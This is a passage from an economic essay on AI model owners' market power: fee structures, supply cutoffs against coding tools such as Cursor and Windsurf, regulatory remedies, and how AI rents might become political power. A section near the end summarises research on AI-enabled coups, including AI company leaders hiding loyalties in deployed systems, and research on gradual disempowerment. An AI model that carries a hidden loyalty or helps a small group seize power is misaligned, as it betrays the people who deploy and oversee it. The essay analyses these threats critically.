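Garicano and Saa-Requejo also expect rents in implementation, the work of reorganising a business around AI. Suppose a tax authority uses a model to look for fraud. Existing models can check the files, but an official has to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model hardly helps with that. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, and that doctors now spend about half their day filling them in. If organisation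 is the bottleneck, firms that know how to reorganise work should earn more than firms that supply the AI.

The case for implementation earning rents is weaker than the case for chips. Consultancies and software firms compete with each other, and if many can do the work well, their customers will keep the gain. Implementation earns rents only for a firm with something others lack, such as a client's trust or exclusive data. AI agents are also learning to do some of the reorganising, so the work that looked messy in May could be a smaller obstacle by the time the data centres now under construction are finished.

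### Two fees and a double harm

If model owners did become scarce enough to set prices, they could charge a usage fee for each task and an access fee that doesn't depend on use. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports its AI from a foreign supplier that has market power and can charge both fees. Firms in the country choose whether to adopt AI, which lowers their costs and replaces some workers, and the fees they pay go abroad.

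When an AI supplier charges for both usage and access, capping one fee shifts the rent to the other. Suppose an accounting firm handles 10,000 queries a year, and its staff cost £5 for each one. It will pay up to £50,000 for an AI that handles them all. The supplier could charge £4 a query plus £10,000 for access. If a regulator caps the usage fee at £2 a query, the supplier can raise the access fee to £30,000, and the firm still pays £50,000.

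A usage fee makes every extra query more expensive, so firms charge their own customers more, while an access fee deters small firms. A new firm that expects 5,000 queries and £35,000 in revenue would pay £30,000 with the usage fee and make a profit, but it would pay £40,000 with the access fee and never open. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist usually charges both fees.

The AI supplier can't raise its usage fee without limit, because firms could go back to employing people. The limit depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere. If they have no better option than answering queries at £3 each, the firm won't pay the supplier £4 for the same work. When workers have poor alternatives, the supplier's fee stays lower because they will accept low wages.

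The "double harm" falls on these workers. Suppose a bookkeeper earning £30,000 loses her job to cheap AI and moves into shop work, where the arrival of others like her has pushed pay down to £24,000. Cheap AI also lowers the prices she pays by 5 per cent, so the first harm leaves her with a wage that buys what about £25,300 bought before. The second harm comes when the supplier raises its fees and prices climb back to 1 per cent below where they started. Her wage then buys what about £24,200 used to, and her old job doesn't come back, because AI at the higher fee is still cheaper than a bookkeeper.

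Competition between models would prevent much of the second harm but not the first, since AI can displace a worker even if it is sold at cost. In the model, regulating both fees helps when the country also has policies that bring displaced workers back into employment. These are theoretical results about a supplier with market power, and they don't measure how much market power Anthropic or OpenAI has today. They suggest that a regulator who watches only the price per token would miss some of that power.

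### How much innovators usually keep

In most industries, innovators have kept very little of the value they created. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that they captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals copied them, while the gain to everyone else continued. Discounting future gains at 9 per cent a year then gives the 2.2 per cent figure.

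Nordhaus compared profits with productivity growth across the whole private economy outside farming, rather than adding up the returns from particular inventions. His result is an average that includes many innovations with no protection from copying, so a company with a patent or a monopoly can do far better. His data also end before most of today's platforms were large. The average is a reasonable starting point for a product that rivals copy within months, as they do with AI models, but a poor guide to Instagram or the App Store.

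A company that keeps only a small share of the value it creates can still earn large profits if it creates enough value. Anthropic's share price seems to require it to earn $150 billion a year. If it kept 2.2 per cent of the value it created, it would need to create nearly $7 trillion a year, about a twentieth of world output. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company points to more than $40 trillion a year of value from knowledge workers, but that figure is the value of the work itself, most of which would exist without AI.

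Estimates of what users gain from AI are much less certain than Nordhaus's average. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024 when multiplied by about 82 million users and 12 months. The leading AI companies' revenue from American customers that year was around $7 billion. On those figures, revenue was about 7 per cent of the combined total of users' gains and company revenue, and the companies were losing money.

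The survey leaves out businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and it is two years old. The market has changed enormously since then. People also struggle to put a price on something they have only recently started using. More importantly, the question was about losing every AI tool at once. Someone who would need $98 a month to give up all of them might need only $2 to swap Claude for Gemini, and the second figure limits what Anthropic can charge her.

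## Model owners entering their customers' businesses

If a Claude user would switch to Gemini to save $2 a month, Anthropic can try to raise the savings needed to lure that user away by building a better model or by making it harder to leave. Rivals tend to match a better model within months. Narayanan and Kapur call the second approach "moving up the stack" and expect the leading AI companies to depend on it. When these companies sell finished products, they enter businesses that their own customers already run.

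The layer just above model access in the model owners' stack includes products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The next layer is software that works from a company's own records, and the top layer is "digital workers" that take over part of a job. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is perhaps the first digital worker from a major AI company. A firm that pays a bookkeeper £30,000 a year might spend £1,000 on her software, so the potential revenue from replacing her is 30 times the revenue from selling her software.

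Two companies with equally good digital bookkeepers would compete on price, as companies with equally good models do. A model owner therefore gains by selling the finished product only if customers find it harder to replace than the model inside it.

Business software has kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur give three reasons: an extra copy costs nothing, customers find it painful to leave, and a product stays useful long enough to repay the cost of building it. The first doesn't apply to AI companies, because every answer uses computing power. The third doesn't either. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Of the three, AI companies could rely only on customers finding it painful to leave.

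Thin margins may not yet be why model owners enter their customers' markets. Qiu, in *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent in about six months. A company with margins like that might enter those markets as a precaution against margins falling later, or because the markets are large.

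### Five ways to hold a customer

Suppose a law firm spends two years correcting an assistant's contract drafts. The assistant would then have the firm's standard clauses, its partners' preferences and a record of past mistakes, which a rival's assistant would lack. Parts of this exist today. Claude stores projects, memory and reusable instructions, according to Sacra, and OpenAI offers a feature that works from a company's own documents. But most company records sit in older systems such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, and Anthropic publishes a standard way of connecting them to AI. The law firm could connect its documents to another assistant, though it might lose the corrections. So far, stored memory probably keeps some teams from switching, but few whole companies.

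AI companies also sell prepaid credits and multi-year agreements, and give discounts for promised spending, but these contracts commit customers to little. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges, and customers' contracted future spending was less than one quarter's revenue. Narayanan and Kapur expect experienced buyers to insist on a way out before they sign.

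Bundling is the strongest of the five today, but it mostly helps the model owners' competitors. Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365, and Google includes Gemini in Workspace. To an office that already pays for one of these, the assistant seems to cost nothing extra, while Anthropic's team plan costs at least $20 a month per person. Claude therefore has to be worth at least that much more than the bundled assistant. OpenAI has also created a bundle by merging its coding tool, Codex, into ChatGPT.

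The evidence for habit comes mostly from individuals. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, an older model, after users protested at losing it. Narayanan and Kapur also suggest that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to do the work themselves, and that buyers who can't judge the quality of advice will stay with a supplier they trust, as they do with lawyers. Both suggestions are plausible, but the GPT-4o protest doesn't show how much more users would pay.

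Charging by result is still mostly a forecast. Suppose a help desk handles 10,000 complaints a month, and the AI needed to answer each one costs 10 cents to run. If competition holds the price near cost, the work brings in about $1,000. At $2 for each complaint resolved, it could bring in $20,000. However, the two sides have to agree on what counts as resolved, since the customer could put three complaints into one ticket and the supplier could close tickets without fixing anything. Charging by result lets a supplier collect more from customers who can't easily leave, but it gives them no reason to stay, and a rival with an equally good model could offer to do the same work for $1.50 per complaint.

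Narayanan and Kapur also looked for the network effect that protects Windows, where more users attract more developers and vice versa. They found little of it in AI. OpenAI's store for custom chatbots was unsuccessful, and the market for Claude plugins is too thin to keep anyone from leaving.

### Cursor and its suppliers

Programming is the field where model owners have gone furthest into their customers' businesses. Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, has relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets 60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both suppliers released competing coding tools in 2025, Anthropic with Claude Code in February and OpenAI with the first version of Codex in April.

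Cursor's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in February 2026 and $3 billion at the end of April. But Claude Code had already overtaken it in late 2025, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to over $10 billion by the end of April and over $14 billion in June, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Cursor gained customers while losing ground to its rival, as the larger photo apps did after Facebook bought Instagram.

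Estimates of Claude Code's revenue and market share vary. Forkast, another news site, attributes roughly $8 billion of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue to it, which is more than twice Huxiu's rate. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (March 2026) cited figures from the research firm CB Insights that gave Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot roughly equal shares, together over 70 per cent. A November 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of business spending on coding models at 54 per cent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out. The two sets of figures may also measure different things, because when Cursor buys Claude for its users, the money could count towards both Anthropic's share of model spending and Cursor's share of tools.

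Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies now have 70 per cent of the enterprise coding market and the leader alone has more than half. That lead may not last. According to one tracking firm, Codex grew by 20.8 per cent and Claude Code by 5.2 per cent in the four weeks to 10 August. Codex reached 20 million weekly users soon afterwards.

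A supplier can put a tool like Cursor at a disadvantage through prices alone. Suppose a developer's monthly work would cost $300 at Anthropic's ordinary token prices but is covered by Anthropic's $200 subscription. A tool that pays $300 for the tokens can't match that price without losing money. Cursor presumably negotiates discounts, so its actual disadvantage would be smaller. If the tokens cost Anthropic $45 to produce, Anthropic still earns $155 from her subscription. Critics say the AI companies sell some subscriptions below cost.

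Cursor's response is consistent with pressure of this kind. It raised its prices, declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the price rises were pushing business customers to Claude Code by July 2026. Some firms left both for open-source harnesses, the programs that give a model the files and tools it needs, and cut their AI coding bills by up to 97 per cent.

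Cursor then agreed in June to sell itself for $60 billion to SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to WPLG's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The price was 20 times Cursor's annualised revenue in April. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the sale was complete and that SpaceX's chips would let it offer better models at lower cost. SpaceX also gets a record of how developers edit code, which is useful for training AI models.

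Competition from its suppliers probably helped to end Cursor's independence, as The Decoder suggests, but it didn't ruin Cursor's owners, because another model owner wanted Cursor's customers. Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor now all belong to companies that make their own models.

### Cutting off a competitor

Model owners can also refuse to sell. Anthropic's commercial terms ban customers from using its services to build a competing product without approval. Read literally, these terms would let Anthropic cut off any coding tool. The bans that Brookings quotes from Google and OpenAI are narrower and cover competing models.

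Anthropic first used this power against Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy it for $3 billion. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf’s Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports*, Windsurf lost direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice, although its chief executive said it was willing to pay for the full capacity. Anthropic said it was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partners. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI's purchase later fell through.

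In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor while developing its own model.

OpenAI did much the same to Cursor after SpaceX bought it. On 28 August 2026 it told SpaceX that it would end the contract supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also said it was giving the maximum notice the contract allowed.

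OpenAI may well believe this, but the decision also helps Codex by making a leading rival less useful. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts. Windsurf's users had the same workaround. Cursor loses the models from its standard menu and any contractual right to new ones, including OpenAI's Astra.

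In all four cases the customer was a rival model owner, belonged to one, or seemed about to become part of one. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor while Claude Code was overtaking it. The four cases are evidence that AI companies won't reliably supply each other, but much weaker evidence that they will cut off an independent firm for making a good application.

A calculation may explain the difference. Suppose Anthropic earns $100 a month from a developer who uses Claude through another company's tool, and $150 if she moves to Claude Code. Cutting off the tool raises Anthropic's revenue only if more than two thirds of the tool's users move to Claude Code. If the tool can offer an equally good model from OpenAI, most of them will probably stay. But when a rival model owner buys the tool, Anthropic can expect the new owner to promote its own model, so Anthropic could lose the $100 even if it kept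 supplying the tool.

Suppliers can also depend on their customers. When OpenAI stopped supplying Cursor, Anthropic was adding capacity for the company, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). Anthropic had also been buying computing from SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, for five months. Because computing was so scarce, Anthropic had good reason not to offend SpaceX.

### The fall in software shares

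In February 2026 Anthropic released plugins that adapt Claude to legal and financial work. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised information and software to professionals, fell on the news. The drop was part of a wider fall in software shares that investors called the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service". Brookings thought the reaction was probably excessive, because most law and finance firms would still want an outside supplier to check such important software.

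A company's share price can fall a long way without any loss of sales. If a company earns £100 million a year, and investors expect this to grow by 5 per cent a year and want a return of 10 per cent, the company is worth £2 billion. If they cut their growth forecast to 2 per cent, it is worth £1.25 billion, a fall of more than a third.

Later results from ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, fit this pattern. BSIC, a student investment club, reports that demand for ServiceNow's AI products rose and the value of its AI contracts grew significantly, yet its share price fell sharply over the year. Investors worried about who would keep the profit from AI, which can't be determined from rising sales.

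Suppose a software company sells a $100 subscription that costs $20 to provide. It adds a $30 AI feature and pays a model owner $15 for the computing behind it. Revenue rises by 30 per cent but gross profit by only 19 per cent, from $80 to $95. If customers then treat the feature as standard and refuse to pay the extra $30, the company still pays the model owner $15, so gross profit drops to $65 even though it has kept all its customers.

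By the middle of 2026, few companies appeared to be replacing their software with AI. Josh Bersin's *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* (2026) found that only about 8 per cent of more than 200 companies were building real business applications with AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40 per cent of nearly 1,000 companies put their cost savings from AI below 10 per cent. Software companies are also making deals with the AI firms they fear. Salesforce has made Claude the default engine inside its platform and owns a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion.

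The results suggest that the plugins had taken little revenue from the established sellers so far. But two or three quarters of healthy sales don't show that the investors were wrong, because they were pricing profits many years ahead.

### Chatbots as shop fronts

Like Instagram, a chatbot that recommends boots determines which shops a buyer sees. Its owner can charge the shop for the recommendation or for the sale. OpenAI has tried both. In September 2025 it announced that Americans could buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, with sellers paying a small fee on each purchase. It later began testing ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions.

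Being recommended by ChatGPT is worth far more to the boot shop than letting customers pay inside the chat. Suppose ten people ask ChatGPT for boots, choose the shop's pair and click through to its website, where one gives up before paying. At a profit of £30 a pair before marketing costs, the shop earns £270. If all ten could pay inside the chat, it would earn £300 before any fee, so it would accept a fee of up to £3 a pair. But if the shop would not otherwise have reached these people, it would pay up to £30 per sale to appear in the answer. Bidding among several similar shops could push the price close to that.

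The result is the same in the app store, where search ads could earn more than the commission. It also means that a cap on checkout fees would not protect most of the shop's margin.

Competition between chatbots may not help the shop much either. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and Gemini more than a billion monthly ones, but a shop has to go through ChatGPT to reach someone who asks only ChatGPT. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Each chatbot's owner can charge merchants a high price for access to its users and compete for those users with free answers and better models. Users then gain at the merchants' expense, and the owner may keep little of the money.

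Users can punish a chatbot owner that goes too far, because they want advice they can trust. In a 2026 Super Bowl ad, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. That promise is easier for Anthropic to keep than it would be for OpenAI, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Anthropic is building software that brands and agencies will use to replace their existing ways of working, not an advertising network. Of the £12,000 that the boot shop spends each month, Anthropic is competing for the agency's £2,000, while OpenAI's ads compete for the £10,000 that now goes to Meta.

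### What limits the squeeze

Outside programming, the model owners are newcomers. Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP already have the customer's records and contracts, and a place in its budget. A company that wants AI to approve expenses may find it easier to add Microsoft's assistant at the next renewal than to give Anthropic access to its accounts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in a June 2026 article that AI giants must not be allowed to "eat the economy", and Microsoft has an obvious interest in preventing this. If incumbents like Microsoft win, small software firms may still lose profits, but to companies that were already powerful.

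Companies have also been unwilling to let AI developers train on their private data. If they stay unwilling, an AI company can't easily use what it learns from one customer to improve its product for the next. Narayanan and Kapur warn that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to change this.

Buyers also spread their work across tools. A study of 100 heavy users of coding tools, reported in Huxiu's *AI编程工具竞争加剧* (2026), found that 96 used Claude Code but only 56 per cent used nothing else. Claude Code accounted for 89 per cent of the tokens they used. That share overstates its lead, because it used about three times as many tokens as Codex on the same tasks. If the other tools all used as few tokens as Codex for the same work, Claude Code did about 73 per cent of the work. Many of these users had moved some of their work to Codex because they kept reaching Claude Code's usage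 limits, so they could switch when they had a reason to.

A model owner that enters its customers' markets risks losing them as customers. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Strictly enforcing its terms also costs a model owner revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

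Spellbook's move protects it only until OpenAI also sells a contract reviewer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all moving into business applications. If all three refuse to supply developers whose products compete with their own, those developers will lose access to the best closed models, though they could still use open-weight ones. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, estimated an 80 per cent chance that a start-up seeking the firm's money uses a Chinese open-source model. But such models would be less useful to a coding tool that competes with Claude Code for the hardest work.

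### Remedies and objections

Narayanan and Kapur want rules on portability and interoperability in place before customers are locked in. They note that competition authorities in America and Britain have focused more on chips, data centres and models than on the products built on them.

A portability rule would let the law firm take its documents, instructions and conversation history to another assistant. The most valuable part may not transfer, because a rival's assistant might not produce the same results even with the old drafts and corrections. Large companies can already demand portability in their contracts, so a rule would mostly help smaller ones, which are the least likely to have staff who can move the data. The rule would still be worth having, because exporting files costs the AI company little and weakens its threat to raise prices.

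Interoperability would let a customer connect any company's AI agent to the software it uses. If the connections are standard, the customer can replace the agent without rebuilding everything around it. But an interoperability rule could strengthen the AI companies it is meant to restrain. Anthropic and OpenAI currently lack the records held in Salesforce and SAP, and would gain access to them if those firms had to open their systems. The rule would therefore need to cover the memory that AI companies build up as well as the records of older software firms. Opening these systems would also create a security risk, since an agent that can read payroll records can leak them.

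The third proposal is equal access. Brookings supports a rule, recommended in a report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that would ban unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions. Under it, Anthropic could not sell Claude to one coding tool and refuse another merely because the second was a stronger competitor. American law doesn't require equal access now, since even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a competitor, and Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to change the law soon.

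Even a new law would be difficult to enforce. OpenAI would say that Cursor under SpaceX is not in a similar position to other customers, because OpenAI no longer trusts Cursor's owner. Anthropic could say that it had no spare computing capacity, as it said about Windsurf, and a regulator would struggle to check. The law would also miss the price squeeze if it compared outside customers only with each other. Anthropic could charge every coding tool $300 for tokens and still sell developers the same work through Claude Code for $200. To catch that, a regulator would have to treat Claude Code as another customer and check what it would have to pay for its tokens.

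An AI company could also escape an equal-access rule by selling less to outsiders. Farrell and Weiser describe a similar case, in which a firm never opens its platform because the law would punish it for closing later. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, predicts that the leading companies will let their model-access businesses decline to protect their more profitable products. The rule might speed up that decline unless it also required the companies to keep selling their best models.

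## From profits to power

In 2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic earned nothing from Windsurf by doing this, but it changed what Windsurf could offer its own users. Many firms earn far more than Anthropic did then but couldn't do anything similar to another company. A shift of profits to the owners of AI would therefore not by itself give them lasting power.

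### Three meanings of concentration

People who say AI will concentrate power may mean that its owners will receive a larger share of income. They may mean that the owners will gain bargaining power over those who depend on them, because a refusal to deal would do more harm. Or they may mean that the owners will have more influence over which laws the government passes and how officials apply them.

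Profits, bargaining power and political influence can each grow without the others. Suppose dividends rise from 5 to 10 per cent of national income, and ten million small savers own the shares. The savers are richer, but none of them gains bargaining power. Anthropic gained bargaining power over Windsurf while giving up income. European farmers produce less than 2 per cent of the EU's output, yet farm policy takes about a third of the EU budget, because farmers organise well and politicians care about their votes.

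### From rents to influence

The argument that rents lead to power works only if the rents last and go to a few companies. Those companies must then turn their money, or other people's dependence on them, into influence. The people whose work AI replaces must also lose the leverage that work gave them, or they could push back.

Rents on AI models have not lasted long so far. Korinek and Vipra note that in September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and most of the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. Platforms have kept their rents for longer. Google's ad exchange, for example, kept its 20 per cent fee for over a decade. A company can still buy a good deal of influence with two or three years of profits, but most kinds of influence require continued spending.

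AI companies' political influence depends more on whether they want the same policies than on how many there are. Five companies that lobby for different copyright rules may cancel each other out, but they are likely to lobby together against a tax that would hit all five.

Korinek and Vipra think that if AI could do any cognitive work, market concentration would probably give the companies controlling it unprecedented power, reaching well beyond the economy. They offer this as a reason to care about competition policy. The weakest step in their argument is the one from market share to social and political control, which they don't explain.

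Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI workers let the same money buy more results. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today because good people are scarce, hard to identify and often attached to their own projects. An AI worker can be copied, costs less and has no such attachments.

Suppose 10,000 volunteers each give ten hours to a campaign for stricter AI rules, and a company spends £1 million opposing it. At £20 an hour for staff, the company gets 50,000 hours of work against the volunteers' 100,000. If AI can do an hour of the same work for £1, the company gets a million hours. The campaign can use AI too, but if it raises only £100,000, it has 200,000 hours including its volunteers' time. The company then has five times as much work behind it, where before it had half as much. AI would therefore favour people with money over people with time. But the volunteers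 still have votes, and politicians will probably take less notice of letters they know were written by software.

People also get leverage from their jobs. If 1,000 tax officials go on strike, a government soon runs short of money, but if AI can do nine tenths of their work, the government can wait out the strike. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI designed to imitate people lowers many workers' wages and increases the market power of a few. *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022) quotes the other half of the argument, that workers assisted by AI can still insist on a share of what they help to produce. Similarly, an ad agency that loses control of its clients' bidding loses leverage over Google and Meta.

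### What a state needs from its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account of how losing work leads to losing political power, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. If AI removes that dependence, they expect voting and consumer choice to weaken too.

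Suppose a government spends £100 million on schools and later collects an extra £150 million in tax from better-paid workers. Even a government that cared nothing for children would pay for the schools. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to £20 million, the schools cost the treasury a net £80 million, and the government keeps funding them only if voters insist.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Drago and Laine centre their argument on the same comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, also makes it. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have spent oil money on housing, health care and public jobs. Judging by the Gulf states,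 a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may keep them comfortable while giving them little say.

Drago and Laine's best case is a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well on wealth that nobody has to work for. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. If that explains why it fared better than other oil-rich countries, the effect of AI revenue on a country may depend mostly on the institutions already in place there.

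The weakest step in both works is the claim that when people stop being economically useful, their votes stop having an effect. Retired people pay less tax than workers and cannot strike, but democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. This counterexample isn't decisive, since workers may support pensions because they expect to draw them one day. Nobody has observed a democracy in which most voters were economically unnecessary, so there is little further evidence on this step.

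Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. People would notice the change, organise and fight over it, and the path could branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies gaining from automation would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make coordinated resistance harder.

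The history of app stores fits both views. Apple lost its commission on linked purchases in the United States only in 2025, four years after the first ruling. Opposition can therefore work, but much more slowly than the change it opposes. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, and expects some of the conflict to be disruptive in itself.

### Taking power without many supporters

A small group could also take control of a government directly, without needing any profits. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. It describes three ways advanced AI might remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into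 systems that others deploy. Or a few insiders could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human security forces limit what a state can do to the population they come from, and that automating those forces weakens the limit even if nobody plans a coup.

The weakest step in the first two routes is that armed forces or ministries must hand over important functions to AI without checking whom it obeys. Armies already guard against disloyal commanders and could buy systems from several suppliers. Sole use of superior AI requires a lead that rivals can't close in time, and the market for models has not yet produced one. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier on balance. Fewer people would need to go along with an order, but whoever controlled the system could also write tighter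 limits into its software.

The danger comes from who commands the systems, whether or not their supplier makes a profit. A company that lost money on every military contract could still be in a position to hide a loyalty in the systems it supplied.

### An eighth of output, or nearly half

The computer scientist Leonard Wossnig quantifies the income part of the argument in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The model follows 2,000 households over 600 periods as robots take over routine work and AI takes over most cognitive work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a markup worth a quarter of the value the cognitive part of the economy produces. That part accounts for about half of output, so the company's rent is about an eighth of the country's output.

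Wossnig then models two ways the rent could grow. If the company's pricing power rises as firms come to rely on AI, the rent reaches about a quarter of output. If AI-run businesses displace others, so that the cognitive part of the economy expands, it reaches about a fifth. If both happen, it approaches half.

Simple multiplication gets close to all of these results.

| Markup, as a share of cognitive output | Cognitive share of the economy | Rent, as a share of total output |
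|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |

The size of the rent therefore depends almost entirely on two numbers that Wossnig assumed. The first-row markup, which Wossnig calls illustrative, draws on estimates for large American firms that other economists dispute. The model also doesn't explain why the markup or the cognitive share would rise, because it has one representative firm, whereas a real economy would have AI-run firms competing with older ones. The eighth is the floor Wossnig takes it to be only if the market stays concentrated. In a separate experiment, enough competition reduces the rent to nothing.

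An eighth of world output would be roughly $15 trillion a year, about a hundred times the annual profit that Anthropic's share price seems to require. The simulation describes a far more automated economy than today's, so the gap doesn't refute it, but even optimistic investors expect much smaller profits.

Ownership changes more than income does. The AI company spends its rent on shares in the host country until it owns about 70 per cent of the country's capital, or more than 80 per cent if its pricing power grows. This result assumes the company has nothing else to spend the money on. If it takes the whole rent home as goods instead, it ends up owning none of the country's capital, but the country's output is roughly 30 per cent lower.

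In Wossnig's model, the richest tenth of households hold 47 per cent of wealth when the AI's owners live in the country, compared with 44 per cent when the owner is foreign. The richest 1 per cent hold about 17 per cent either way. The model divides the rent among shareholders in proportion to what they own, so it can't produce a tiny group of AI billionaires. It also includes no politics beyond tax rates, so it supports the claim about income but doesn't test whether that income leads to influence.

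### Competition and taxation

Competition is the most direct way to reduce a large rent. In the simulation, it cuts the foreign company's share of the country's capital from 69 per cent towards zero. But workers' share of income barely changes, because the owners of computing equipment also benefit when the rent disappears. Competition can therefore stop AI companies from getting rich and still not restore the leverage that displaced workers lost. Korinek and Vipra add that competition may conflict with safety, since releasing a model for anyone to run helps competition but could be dangerous if the model is capable enough.

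Taxation leaves the rent in place and redistributes it. Ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing in the simulation, because the local business pays the rent abroad as a licence fee and deducts it as a cost. The table shows the results for other taxes.

| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI, share of output | Capital owned abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the rent | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
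| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Companies would respond to these taxes. If they can book the fees in a low-tax country, revenue from a combination of the taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. If they also supply less AI when taxes rise, output may fall by about a fifth.

While margins are thin, a levy on revenue would also mostly raise costs, and customers would pay some of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested taxing model companies' revenue at 3 per cent. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue that would be about $510 million, but the company made an operating loss of $600 million that quarter, so there was no rent to tax. A fixed charge per token, which *Position* favours, would need constant revision as prices change. Ten cents on a million tokens that sell for $10 is a 1 per cent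 tax, but it becomes a 13 per cent tax if the price falls 13-fold in a year.

Drago and Laine doubted in 2025 that redistribution would reach the top of the political agenda. They relied on a history of inequality which found that only war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics had ever greatly reduced it. Wossnig's survey of the 2026 debate lists proposals from Amodei, a senator, a Senate candidate and several business figures. Proposals are far from law, but these suggest that the subject is no longer neglected.

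A harder objection is that redistribution makes people depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxes have historically given citizens a hold over governments, which need the money. If governments instead hand out income from AI, they gain a hold over citizens. One of Wossnig's experiments shows how far this could go. A wealth tax of about 2 per cent cuts the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one household owns everything. It does this mostly by transferring shares to the state, which ends up with a fund worth several years of national output.

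*Position* concludes that governments should pass such taxes soon, while they still need their citizens' support. This is a good argument for acting early, but governments can repeal the taxes later. The taxes would probably last longer if the money went to people automatically, as a right, than if ministers decided each year who received it.

### Shares, states and other owners

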